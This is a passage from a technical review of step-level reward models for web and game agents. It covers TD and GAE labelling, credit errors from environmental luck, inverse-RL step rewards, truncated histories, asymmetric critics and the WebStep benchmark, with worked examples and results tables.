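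A single residual depends heavily on the model's own errors. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), a standard technique from reinforcement learning, therefore adds up the later residuals as well, with weights that shrink at each step:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \hat{Q}_t = \hat{A}_t + M_{t-1}.$$

At the last step $T$, the label is simply the run's final grade $r$. The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and Xi and colleagues use 0.95. If $\gamma = 1$ and the last residual compares the grade with the score before it, the sum simplifies to a weighted average:

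$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\big(M_t + \lambda M_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} M_{T-1}\big) + \lambda^{n} r, \qquad n = T - t.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the label is the final grade, the same as a Monte Carlo label from one rollout. With $\lambda = 0$, the label is the model's current score, so it provides no training signal. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ mix the final grade with the model's scores for this step and later steps.

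In the booking example, the agent requests the Friday slot (true value 0.66), reaches either an accepted page (0.9) or a refusal page (0.3), and finishes two steps later. Suppose the model already scores these steps correctly. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the request gets the label 0.98 if the site accepts it and the run succeeds, and 0.05 if the site refuses it and the run fails. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these labels are 0.81 and 0.41. Over all possible runs, the labels average 0.66 in both settings, but their standard deviation is 0.44 with $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.17 with $\lambda = 0.5$. The raw grade has a standard deviation of 0.47, so Xi and colleagues' setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ removes little of the noise in a run this short. A lower $\lambda$ would remove more, but the labels would repeat the model's mistakes.

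The scores have more influence in longer runs. The final grade carries 77% of the weight at the first step of a six-step run, and 38% at the first step of a twenty-step run.

The label for the progress term also simplifies. Under the same assumptions,

$$\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{A}_t .$$

Neighbouring labels in a run both consist largely of the same final grade, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the progress term therefore trains the model towards a score change of only one twentieth of the estimated advantage. As the formulas are written, the term mainly discourages large jumps between neighbouring scores.

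### Results in a simulated shop and two games

Xi and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. WebShop contains 1.18 million real products, and the agent has six turns to find and buy one that fits an instruction. In BabyAI the agent moves objects and unlocks doors in a grid world, and in TextCraft it makes Minecraft items by following recipes. Both games allow 20 turns.

The main comparison uses beam search. An "8×8" search samples eight next actions for each of eight partial runs, then keeps the eight continuations with the highest scores. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. The baselines are an outcome reward model and a process value model, which labels every step of a run with the run's final grade. The agents are Qwen2.5 models from 2024 with 0.5 billion or 3 billion parameters.

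| Environment and agent | Outcome reward model | Process value model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 0.5B | 8.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| WebShop, 3B | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI, 0.5B | 78.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| BabyAI, 3B | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft, 0.5B | 27.8 | 26.8 | 32.9 |
| TextCraft, 3B | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

The figures are success rates in per cent for WebShop and TextCraft, and average rewards for BabyAI. Without search, a 3B agent fine-tuned on expert runs succeeded in 46.0% of WebShop tasks.

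AgentPRM has the highest score in every row, but the test sets are small: 100 tasks for WebShop, 90 for BabyAI and 97 for TextCraft. A success rate near 50% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points if the results are independent. The methods were tested on the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. With the 3B agent, AgentPRM leads the process value model by 21.5 points in WebShop, which is more than three standard errors. Its lead in TextCraft is 12.4 points, or 12 tasks, which is less than two standard errors. In BabyAI its lead is 0.7 points, which is no evidence of a difference, and in a smaller 2×2 search with the 0.5B agent the process value model was ahead by 1.7 points. The strongest evidence for the method therefore comes from one agent in one environment, the 3B agent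 in WebShop.

Xi and colleagues also describe AgentPRM as more than eight times as compute-efficient as the baselines. That figure is based on the number of runs Best-of-N has to sample with the reward model, averaged over the three environments. It does not include the compute used to produce the labels.

#### Cost compared with Monte Carlo labels

To produce Monte Carlo labels, Xi and colleagues sampled one run per task and started 16 rollouts after every step. This took 1.9 times as many tokens as producing the TD labels in WebShop and 2.8 times as many in BabyAI.

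The ratio grows with the length of the runs. A run of $T$ steps has on average about $T/2$ steps left after each action, so sixteen rollouts from every step generate about $(T-1)/2$ times as many steps as sixteen complete runs. That is twice as many for five-step runs, in line with the measured ratios, and would be nearly ten times as many for twenty-step runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods assign credit to single steps, calls Monte Carlo labelling prohibitively expensive for agents because it has to repeat interactions with the environment. The ratios that Xi and colleagues measured are far from prohibitive, but their runs were short and their environments were free to use.

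The TD labels also led to slightly better results than Monte Carlo labels. With TD labels, 8×8 search scored 76.0% against 70.5% in WebShop, and 89.8 against 88.3 in BabyAI. TD labels were ahead in all twelve agent comparisons, although most gaps were only one or two points and the comparisons shared the same test tasks. The gap was wider in grade-school mathematics, at 74.7% against 65.0% when choosing among 64 solutions.

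These comparisons do not show that TD labels are better than an average over rollouts, because the Monte Carlo version used the any-success rule, which discards most of the information in its 16 rollouts. Averaging the same 16 outcomes would have required no extra rollouts and might have performed as well as the TD labels.

#### The progress term and reinforcement learning

When Xi and colleagues trained the 3B reward model without $\mathcal{L}_A$, performance fell with every sampling strategy they tried. They show the drop in a chart but don't say how large it was relative to the noise. The experiment supports keeping the term, but doesn't establish that it works by measuring progress. Smoothing the scores could produce the same benefit, because a search that repeatedly keeps the highest-scoring candidate is easily misled by a single score that is much too high.

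AgentPRM also served as the reward model for training agents in BabyAI and TextCraft with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Training was more stable and reached higher scores than with the baseline reward models. However, the reward for each run was only the model's score for the last step, so the experiment tested how well AgentPRM scores whole runs. It does not show whether the scores for earlier steps would help an agent learn.

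### Skill and luck in the difference between two scores

The advantage of the action at step $t$ is $Q_t - V_t$, where $Q_t$ is short for $Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t)$ and $V_t$ is the state value at that step. The progress term uses $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$ instead. Xi and colleagues replace $V_t$ with $Q_{t-1}$ on the grounds that transitions in their setting are deterministic, which makes the two equal.

If several pages are possible, $Q_{t-1}$ is the average of their values, while $V_t$ is the value of the one that actually appeared. Adding and subtracting $V_t$ gives

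$$Q_t - Q_{t-1} = \underbrace{\big(Q_t - V_t\big)}_{\text{advantage: skill}} \;+\; \underbrace{\big(V_t - \mathbb{E}[V_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}]\big)}_{\text{luck}} .$$

The names come from *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024). Its opening example is a lottery in which two people pick numbers and one of them wins. Both choices had the same expected reward, so the difference in outcome is luck. To define luck in longer tasks, Pan and Schölkopf imagine a second player, called nature, who chooses the next state after each of the agent's actions according to the environment's probabilities. Luck is then nature's advantage, meaning how much better the chosen state is than nature's average choice.

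In the booking example, luck is 0.9 − 0.66 = +0.24 when the slot is free and 0.3 − 0.66 = −0.36 when it is taken. Luck averages to zero because the slot is free with probability 0.6 and taken with probability 0.4. If the agent takes an average action, one with an advantage of zero, the difference between the two scores still gives that action +0.24 on the accepted page and −0.36 on the refusal page.

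Standard temporal differences also contain luck, but they assign it to the action before the page appears. The restaurant's page has a state value of 0.68, and the table is based on the assumption that the step before the request also scored 0.68.

| Credit | Slot free | Slot taken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard temporal difference, for the request | +0.22 | −0.38 | −0.02 |
| Difference between scores, for the request | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
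| Difference between scores, for an average next action | +0.24 | −0.36 | 0.00 |

Xi and colleagues' version is better than the standard one for the request itself, because it gives the true advantage of −0.02 whatever the site replies, while the standard version needs many requests to average out the replies. But it introduces an error at the next action. An average action on the accepted page always receives +0.24 instead of 0, so more data does not remove the error. It is therefore wrong to read a positive difference as progress when the site replies at random. On the accepted page, any action with an advantage above −0.24 counts as progress, while on the refusal page the advantage must exceed 0.36.

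#### News has the same effect as chance

Luck can arise even in Xi and colleagues' simulated environments, because a reward model can't predict exactly what the simulator will return. When the agent searches WebShop for a red kettle under $30, the results are fixed in advance, but the model has to score the search before it receives them. Its best score is an average over all the shops and instructions that fit the history. Once the page shows three suitable kettles, or none, the correct prediction rises or falls sharply for a reason unrelated to the agent's next action. $Q_{t-1}$ and $V_t$ would be equal only for a model that had memorised the product database.

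Xi and colleagues found that AgentPRM gives higher scores to actions in successful runs than to actions in failed ones, and they take this as evidence that it assigns credit well. However, the same pattern would appear if the agent acted equally well in all runs and only the pages differed, so the difference in scores alone can't show that AgentPRM assigns credit well.

Zhang makes a related distinction between decision errors, where the agent knew enough but chose badly, and information gaps, where it lacked a fact that no available action could have revealed. A third group is exploratory actions, where the agent was right to look for information even if the immediate result was bad. According to Zhang, most current methods do not separate the three. In a detailed audit of 42 methods, 24 explicitly address environments whose next state doesn't follow from the visible text, and only 10 explicitly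 address partial observability.

### Where luck cancels and where it does not

Luck does not distort the ranking when the agent chooses between actions at a single point. All candidates on the refusal page share the same previous action and page, so every difference includes the same −0.36.

The change in predicted success can, however, misrank actions from different branches of a search. Suppose a search has two copies of the site. In one, the site accepted the request, and the agent then took a poor action with a value of 0.80, which is 0.10 below the average for that page. In the other, the site refused the request, and the agent found an excellent action with a value of 0.50, which is 0.20 above the average for that page. The differences from 0.66 are +0.14 and −0.16, so the poor action looks better than the excellent one.

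Whether this is a mistake depends on what the comparison is for. If both copies can continue and the user keeps the result of the chosen one, the search should prefer the copy with the accepted request, because the request really was accepted there and 0.80 is higher than 0.50. If the copies are used only to plan what to do on the live site, the search would be recommending a sequence of actions because the table happened to be free in one copy, and it may not be free on the live site. If the comparison is used to select training examples, the agent is trained on the poor action and the excellent one is discarded.

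The same problem affects whole runs. Pan and Schölkopf show that a run's total reward equals the value at the start plus all the skill and all the luck along the way. With a single grade at the end and no discount, this is

$$r(\tau) = V_0 + \sum_{t} \mathrm{Adv}_t + \sum_{t} \mathrm{Luck}_t .$$

For a successful booking after an accepted request, the sum is $1 = 0.68 - 0.02 + 0.24 + 0.10$, where the last number combines the skill and luck of all remaining steps. For a failure after a refusal, it is $0 = 0.68 - 0.02 - 0.36 - 0.30$. The agent did the same thing in both runs until the site replied, but ranking the runs by their total or by the score of their last step cannot show this.

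#### More variance in training

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of each action in proportion to its credit. Luck in the credit does not bias these methods in the long run, because every action on the accepted page receives the same extra 0.24. The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so raising them all equally does not change them.

The effect can be large when there are few samples. If the agent visits an accepted page only once, the action it takes there becomes more likely even if it was a poor one. In the booking example, the luck term has a standard deviation of 0.29, while the two first moves have advantages of only +0.02 and −0.02. Training needs a great many runs to recover such a small signal from this much noise.

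The progress term reduces the swings more crudely, by discouraging jumps between neighbouring scores. This pulls the scores on both pages towards the request's score of 0.66. In a version of the example with one average action left after the site's reply, $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the combined loss is lowest when the model scores that action 0.79 on the accepted page, where the correct score is 0.90, and 0.47 on the refusal page, where it is 0.30. This reduces the effect of luck on the scores, but it also reduces the effect of real differences in skill, and the scores are no longer accurate probabilities of success.

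#### Estimating the value of the current page

Removing luck from the credit requires an estimate of $V_t$ for the page that appeared. One way to get this estimate is to have the agent propose several actions on that page, score them with an existing step reward model and average the scores. An average action then receives a credit of about zero on both pages. This requires extra text generation but no extra interaction with the site. Another way is to train a model that predicts success from the current history alone. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes this as the standard approach in methods that train a value model alongside the agent, and its formal setup includes both random transitions and partial observability.

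Pan and Schölkopf instead learn the luck term. Their method trains a model of the environment's transitions to make luck average to zero for each state and action. They tested it on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, some deterministic and some random. The agents trained for 10 million frames, with 20 random seeds, on data that earlier versions of their policy had collected. The version with the luck term did clearly better than the version without it in the random games, and about equally well in the deterministic ones. This fits the theory well, but these small games have few states, and a transition model for live websites would be much harder to learn. They also name the extra computation as a limitation.

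*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) has since questioned the deterministic assumption for language-model agents. It derives step scores from the probabilities that a model assigns to its own text before and after training. An earlier form of that derivation replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the state that occurs, as Xi and colleagues do. The paper accepts this substitution for reasoning in text but not for agents, because replies from users, tools and the environment are not deterministic. In its account, the only random transition is the environment's response to a completed action. While the agent is writing the action, each new state is the old text plus one token.

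### Learning step values from demonstrations

Both methods named AgentPRM need a grade for every finished run. Choudhury also proposed InversePRM, which uses expert demonstrations instead of grades. It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function under which the expert outperforms any other policy.

The usual procedure would first infer a reward for single steps and then compute step values from it, over and over. InversePRM avoids the inner computation by writing the reward as a difference between step values:

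$$r(h_t, a_t) = Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(h_{t+1}, a')\big].$$

This method uses the temporal difference in reverse, expressing an unknown reward in terms of the values rather than using a known reward to correct them. Here $Q$ is the expected sum of the inferred rewards, whereas the step values so far have been probabilities of success.

Training again has three stages. The current policy first plays the tasks, and its steps join a collection of steps from all earlier policies. These are the negative examples, and the expert's steps are the positive ones. For every step in both sets, the current policy then proposes a next action $a'$. In the second stage, the reward model learns to tell the two sets apart from the difference $D = Q_\phi(h_t, a_t) - \gamma Q_\phi(h_{t+1}, a')$:

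$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log \sigma(D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}\big[\log\big(1 - \sigma(D)\big)\big].$$

The third stage trains the policy on the new scores, exactly as in Choudhury's AgentPRM.

#### Results on ALFWorld

The expert was an 8B Llama 3 model from Choudhury's earlier work, trained with feedback from GPT-4o that drew on privileged information. It supplied 10,000 demonstrations in the household game ALFWorld and succeeded in 91.0% of the test games.

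| Policy (3B agent) | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the demonstrations | 63.4 |
| InversePRM, iteration 1 | 82.8 |
| InversePRM, iteration 2 | 86.6 |
| Choudhury's AgentPRM, iteration 1 | 73.9 |
| Choudhury's AgentPRM, iteration 2 | 85.8 |

The agent trained with InversePRM succeeded in 86.6% of the 134 games, compared with 63.4% for the agent trained by imitation. The difference of 31 games is far outside the margin of error. Choudhury attributes it to the fact that an agent trained only to copy the expert never sees how to recover from its own mistakes. With InversePRM, the agent plays the game during training, makes those mistakes and receives scores for its attempts to recover.

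InversePRM was 9 points ahead of AgentPRM after one iteration, using 10,000 demonstrations against AgentPRM's 70,000 graded rollouts, but after two iterations they were one game apart. The demonstrations saved time but did not lead to a clearly better agent. InversePRM also needs an expert that can already do the task, and its final agent did not fully match the expert used here. In games with two objects, the agent succeeded 64.7% of the time and the expert 94.1%.

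#### The missing average over next states

Choudhury's identity averages over the agent's next action but not over the next state. In a random environment it needs both:

$$r(h_t, a_t) = Q^{\pi}(h_t, a_t) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{h_{t+1}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q^{\pi}(h_{t+1}, a')\big].$$

The booking numbers show the effect of leaving out one average, if we treat them as InversePRM's learned values and apply no discount. The request itself earns no reward, so the right-hand side should be $0.66 - 0.66 = 0$. If the value of one observed page replaces the average, the right-hand side is $0.66 - 0.9 = -0.24$ when the slot is free and $0.66 - 0.3 = +0.36$ when it is taken. These are the changes in predicted success with their signs reversed, so the same request appears to earn a negative reward after good luck and a positive one after bad luck.

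More data would not cancel this error completely. The loss is convex, so values of $D$ that vary around zero give a higher average loss than a constant zero (0.704 against 0.693 in this example). The model can therefore lower its loss by scoring the accepted page and the refusal page more alike than it should. This incentive is small for a single step with this much randomness, but it is present at every random step in training.

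ALFWorld only partly hides the problem. A drawer's contents are fixed within one game, but a reward model whose only input is the history can't predict them any better than it can predict the restaurant's reply.

To use InversePRM on a live site, a developer could train a second model to predict the average value of the next page from the history and the action, then subtract that prediction instead of the value of the page that appeared. The second model's training data would need to include many similar requests with different results. Demonstrations that recorded only successful bookings would be a poor source, because they would contain no refusals and the model would overestimate the average value of the page that follows a request.

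## Long histories and hidden state

A step reward model can only use what its input contains. A shortened history may leave out facts that earlier pages displayed, and even a complete history lacks facts that no page displayed.

### What the model reads

Choudhury defines the input as all observations and actions so far. This is practical in ALFWorld, where observations are short texts. Putta and colleagues point out that the code of a web page can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read. At 200,000 tokens each, ten pages would come to two million. Their agent therefore keeps its past actions but only the current page:

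$$h_t = (a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

An "action" here includes the agent's thought before the click and its explanation afterwards. The first action also includes a plan. These texts are the agent's only memory of pages it can no longer read.

*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar choice for a reward model that compares two proposed actions. The model takes as input the instruction, the past actions with the reasoning behind them, and the current page as an accessibility tree, a text list of the visible interactive elements and their attributes. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search system for web tasks, defines the score as a function of every observation and action so far. However, its formula for computing the score includes only the instruction, a checklist of subgoals, the current page and the proposed action.

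| Input as written | Earlier pages | Earlier actions | Earlier reasoning | Current page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhury | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Putta and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Dihan and colleagues, definition | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Dihan and colleagues, scoring formula | no | no | no | yes |

The agent's view of the current page can be incomplete too. The standard accessibility tree omits pop-up alerts, which may contain error messages, so Dihan and colleagues add them. When a page is too long for the model, their agent sees only the part inside the browser window and has to scroll to see the rest.

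### Histories that look alike

Suppose an agent has to reserve a table for Friday. It has set the site's date filter to Friday and now sees a list of restaurants, each with a "Reserve" button. The list doesn't display the date, so the page is the same whether the filter is still set to Friday or the site has silently reset it to today's date. Clicking the first button leads to success with probability 0.9 if the filter is still set to Friday and 0.1 if it was reset.

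Let $g$ be the rule that shortens a history, and $z = g(h)$ the result. If both runs have the same $z$, the model must give both clicks the same score. The best it can do is

$$S^*(z, a) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}(h,a) \mid g(h) = z,\, a\big] = \sum_{h:\, g(h)=z} \Pr(h \mid z, a)\; Q^{\pi}(h,a).$$

This is the average value over all histories that look alike after shortening. Choudhury's cross-entropy loss and the squared loss that Xi and colleagues use are both lowest at this average. If the two runs are equally common, the score is 0.5, which is off by 0.4 for each run. More data or a larger model can't reduce this error, because the input does not contain the fact that distinguishes them.

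The average also depends on how often each history occurs in training. If the site had reset the filter in only one training run out of ten, the score would be 0.82. If resets later became as common as intact filters, the correct score for the same input would fall to 0.5.

Suppose the agent can also start the search again, which has a value of 0.6 in both runs. If the reward model sees the full history, the agent would choose "Reserve" when the filter is intact and a new search when it is not, and would succeed 75% of the time on average. If the model sees only the shortened history and scores "Reserve" at 0.5, the agent would always start again and succeed 60% of the time. Shortening the history lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points here, even though the model's scores are still perfectly calibrated.

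Which inputs avoid this loss depends on where the reset left a trace:

| Where the evidence of the reset is | Score from page and past actions | Score from full history | Score with access to the site's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the order of the actions: the site clears the date whenever the agent changes the neighbourhood | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| On an earlier page, in a notice that appeared once | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
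| Only on the server, where the session expired | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 |

When the history is shortened, the agent's own notes can preserve a notice from an earlier page, but only if the agent read the notice and wrote it down. An agent that missed the reset may instead have written "the results now show Friday". A reward model trained on enough such runs would learn how far to rely on that sentence, whereas one trained on fewer may treat it as true.

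Zhang and colleagues found a related error in their own reward model. The task was to set a status on GitLab, a site for managing code projects. One proposed action had a fitting explanation ("Set status") but the wrong element number, 6780 instead of 6678. The reward model had listed correct element references among its criteria, yet it accepted the number and preferred that action. It relied on the agent's description even though the evidence was on the current page this time.

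### Tests of history length, summaries and screenshots

Sending the full history at every step makes the total amount of text grow with the square of the number of steps, so a run that is twice as long has roughly four times as much text to process. *Understanding Automated Web GUI Testing* (2026) gave language models that test websites the last five steps, the last 20 steps or the full history, and compared how much of the site's code their tests executed. Histories made of page descriptions did not scale well to longer contexts. With brief notes on which functions the model had already tried, results improved at first as the history grew, then declined.

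Longer histories can also hurt single decisions. *HiconAgent* (2025) ran an agent for graphical interfaces on each sample with zero, one or two earlier steps in its input, eight times for each length. The best length varied between samples, and more history sometimes lowered the average reward. This evidence is weaker than it appears because an average of eight runs is very noisy. If rewards are 1 or 0 with a true mean of 0.5, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.25, so chance alone would make different lengths look best on different samples. The researchers discarded samples with differences below 0.05, but unequal averages of eight such rewards differ by at least 0.125, so this filter would remove only ties.

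History summaries help only if they keep the right facts. In *GUI-Rise* (2025), adding summaries to an agent brought minor gains, and the paper suggests that poor summaries misled it. Results improved further when training also rewarded summary quality. *AndroTMem* (2026) compares raw screenshots and actions with a text summary and with short records of completed milestones. In two of its examples, agents given the raw history repeated a step they had already completed, even though the evidence was in their input. One posted its comment again, and the other added an item to the cart a second time.

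*STAMP* (2026), a training method for phone agents, combines both approaches. The agent reads the last five rounds in full, but only the action and a memory field from older rounds. In the date filter example, the agent would see a one-time notice for five rounds, and after that only a note in the memory field.

All these tests concern agents. A reward model might need less history than an agent does because it only compares a few proposed actions, or more because it has to notice when the agent has forgotten something. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, found signs of the second possibility in a step reward model that scores actions against a checklist. One of the model's three most frequent errors was misreading the current state, often because it did not account for the effects of earlier actions. These errors led the agent to repeat steps.

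The same paper also tests screenshots as input to a step reward model. At every step of a task, the model ranks five actions, one of them from a human demonstration. A task counts as correct only if the model ranks the human's action first at every step.

| Test set (3B model) | Text only, % correct | Text and screenshot, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, new tasks | 55.0 | 42.5 |
| Mind2Web, new websites | 43.6 | 41.0 |
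| Mind2Web, new domains | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| WebArena | 60.0 | 65.0 |

The text-only version did better on all three sets from Mind2Web, a collection of demonstrations on real websites. The screenshot version led on WebArena, which consists of self-hosted sites. Every percentage reported for WebArena is a multiple of five, which suggests a test of 20 tasks, so that lead would be a single task. The two versions also started from different base models, so the table does not isolate the effect of the screenshots.

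Kim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by prompting three general-purpose models to act as judges, each reading the page with and without a screenshot. They scored the judges by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the human's action is ranked first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. When the judges had a checklist, adding the screenshot lowered the score in all twelve comparisons, by between 0.3 and 10 points on a scale of 100. The models included GPT-4o, and newer ones may use images better. Screenshots may still contain useful information, since Zhang and colleagues say their text-only model misses layout and visual cues.

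### Actions that pay off through what they reveal

In the date filter example, the agent could also open the filter panel and look. This takes extra clicks, so suppose its value is 0.88 if the filter is intact. If the site has reset the filter, the agent can set Friday again, and the value is 0.80. For an agent that considers both cases equally likely,

$$Q(\text{look}) = 0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.80 = 0.84, \qquad Q(\text{reserve}) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5.$$

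Checking the date first is far better, but a judge that scores each action by how close it comes to a confirmed reservation would rate "Reserve" higher, because that button leads straight to the booking form. The judge can detect the extra step immediately, but the benefit appears only later, in runs where the agent finds that the date is wrong and corrects it. An agent repairing a program has a similar choice when a test fails. Reading the error log changes no code, but it can show which of two files needs the repair.

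The value of checking the panel depends on what the agent already knows. If the filter is intact with probability $p$, reserving is worth $0.1 + 0.8p$ and checking is worth $0.80 + 0.08p$, so reserving is better only when $p$ exceeds about 0.97. Right after the agent has checked the panel, $p$ is close to 1 and a second check is a waste. A reward model that is not given the earlier steps cannot distinguish the first check from the second.

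The agent also has to act on what it finds. If it never corrected a wrong date, opening the panel would be worth $0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.49$, slightly less than reserving at once. Step values estimated from the agent's own runs account for this, but a judge that rewards checking in general does not.

Existing reward models can underrate useful actions and overrate unhelpful ones. Kim and colleagues report that their model gave a low score to scrolling, although it would have revealed the information the agent needed. Zhang and colleagues report a similar error by the same model on GitLab. The agent had to find the merge request (a proposed code change) that a broken link referred to, and the page listed several. The checklist included reviewing the merge request, and the model treated opening an arbitrary one as completing that item, although nothing connected it to the link.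 The model therefore scored this action above using the search box.

WebArbiter chose the search box in that case, but it overrated information gathering in another. The task was to check a to-do list, and the agent could either click the link or hover the pointer over it. WebArbiter preferred hovering, on the grounds that this might reveal details without leaving the page, but hovering did nothing. The accessibility tree doesn't record whether an element reacts to the pointer, so WebArbiter could not tell from it what hovering would reveal. Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common either error is.

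Training data may contribute to the underrating of actions that only gather information. In Kim and colleagues' data, the preferred action is the one a human demonstrator took, and the rejected actions are different ones that models proposed. A demonstrator who already knows where the date setting is has no reason to open a panel to check it. The researchers use rules to remove valid alternatives from the rejected actions, but it is hard to write a rule that recognises when checking is useful.

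### Showing a training-time critic the hidden facts

On a self-hosted site, developers can read the database and the filter settings directly. The agent won't have this information on a real site, but a critic, a value model used only in training, can use it. Such methods are called asymmetric actor-critic methods because the critic gets more information than the agent (the actor).

If the critic reads the history and the true state $s$ together, its scores average to the correct step value:

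$$Q^{\pi}(h,a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid h)\; Q^{\pi}(h, s, a).$$

When the session has expired on the server, even a model with the full history can only score "Reserve" at 0.5. The critic scores it at 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the recorded date. The final grades vary around the critic's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the training signal is less noisy.

A critic that is given the true state also needs the history, because the agent's next actions depend on what it has seen, which is not part of the site's state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) analyses the bias that results from leaving the history out. Suppose the site has reset the filter in two runs, and in both the agent is about to open a restaurant's page. In one run it saw the reset notice and will correct the date later, so the action has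 a value of 0.8. In the other it missed the notice, and the value is 0.1. The site is in the same state both times, so a critic given only this state cannot distinguish the two runs and scores both actions at the average, 0.45.

Their remedy keeps the state information without introducing the bias. In tests on problems with much hidden information, agents trained this way reached better policies, learned faster, or both, compared with agents whose critic lacked the state or used it in the biased way. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains part of the benefit for agents with limited memory and linear critics. In that setting, access to the state removes the error terms that arise when different histories leave the agent with the same memory.

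A critic that reads both the state and the full history again has to process long web pages. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) replaces the history with the agent's memory. The critic loses nothing it needs, because facts the agent has forgotten can't influence its later actions, and facts that still affect the site are in the state. For an agent like that of Putta and colleagues, the critic could read the past actions, the current page and the site's database, without any earlier pages.

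The experiments used two quadrotors (small four-rotor aircraft), one chasing the other. The memory-state critic learned faster than the version that read the full history and reached better results. In an arena with walls, it slightly outperformed a critic that read only the state. The bias has a clear theoretical basis, but its practical effect in these experiments was small. The effect could be larger for a web agent whose behaviour depends heavily on its notes.

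#### Turning the critic's scores into training labels

Even correct scores from such a critic can mislead if developers convert them into preference pairs one run at a time. As with single runs in the booking example, the pairs record which action scored higher but not by how much. "Reserve" scores slightly higher whenever the filter is intact and much lower when it is not, so most pairs could favour it even if it is worse on average. A reward model that reads only the agent's history should therefore learn from the numerical scores and average them over runs whose histories look alike.

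The critic must also predict the success of the actual agent, which doesn't know the filter's setting. An agent that knew the setting would never need to check it, so a critic trained on its runs would score every check as wasted effort. Imitating an informed agent has the same flaw, and *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* cites earlier work that found such imitation suboptimal.

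### A benchmark that records the hidden state

WebStep, the benchmark from *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, keeps a usable record of hidden facts. Its sites cover areas such as mail, shopping and housing, with 180 tasks each. The state has two parts, $s = (s^p, s^i)$. The first records the agent's position in the interface, including the address, search and filter settings, page number and open windows. The second records which facts about the items the site has already revealed to the agent, such as a product's price or seller. The program that holds this state updates it after every click and then redraws the page from it, so the record always matches the site.

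Many tasks contain "hard negatives", which are wrong items that share the correct item's visible attributes in the list but differ in a detail shown only on the item's own page. Exactly one item satisfies the instruction, so if it looks identical to three hard negatives in the list, an agent that picks one of the four without opening any has a one-in-four chance of being right. Hard negatives therefore make information gathering necessary and let researchers control how much of it a task requires.

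Exploration succeeds if the last item page the agent opened before its final action belongs to the correct item. Execution is the success rate among runs where exploration succeeded. Coverage is the share of task-relevant facts the agent had seen when it committed to an answer.

| Agent | Success (%) | Exploration (%) | Execution (%) | Coverage (%) | Interface steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 18.9 |
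| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 28.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 22.1 |
| OpenAI agent (GPT-5.4) | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 19.7 |
| Claude agent (Sonnet 4.6) | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 14.3 |

The success rates are slightly inflated because the benchmark also counts runs in which the agent found the right item and had enough information but never took the final action. The agents differ more in exploration than in execution. The Claude agent also took the fewest steps but still saw almost all of the relevant facts, so good information gathering doesn't require long runs. The comparison does not show that higher coverage causes success, since a more capable model may do better at both.

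To find where runs went wrong, the researchers matched successful and failed runs of the same task up to the last state they shared. For all six agents, when the failed run committed to an answer too early, it had most often skipped opening item pages and moving to other parts of the site. The three small agents had also skipped a search in 10 to 16% of these cases, compared with 1 to 3% for the OpenAI and Claude agents. As the number of hard negatives rose from one to three, those two agents kept about 90% of their exploration success, while the other four lost 26 to 49% of theirs.

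The researchers used WebStep to evaluate agents and did not train a critic on it. For a developer who wants to do so, the list of revealed facts records what the site displayed, not what the agent can still see. The Fara and Claude agents, for example, keep only their three latest screenshots, so a seller's name displayed ten steps ago is still on the list but may no longer be in the agent's input. The critic should therefore receive the agent's current input along with the recorded state.

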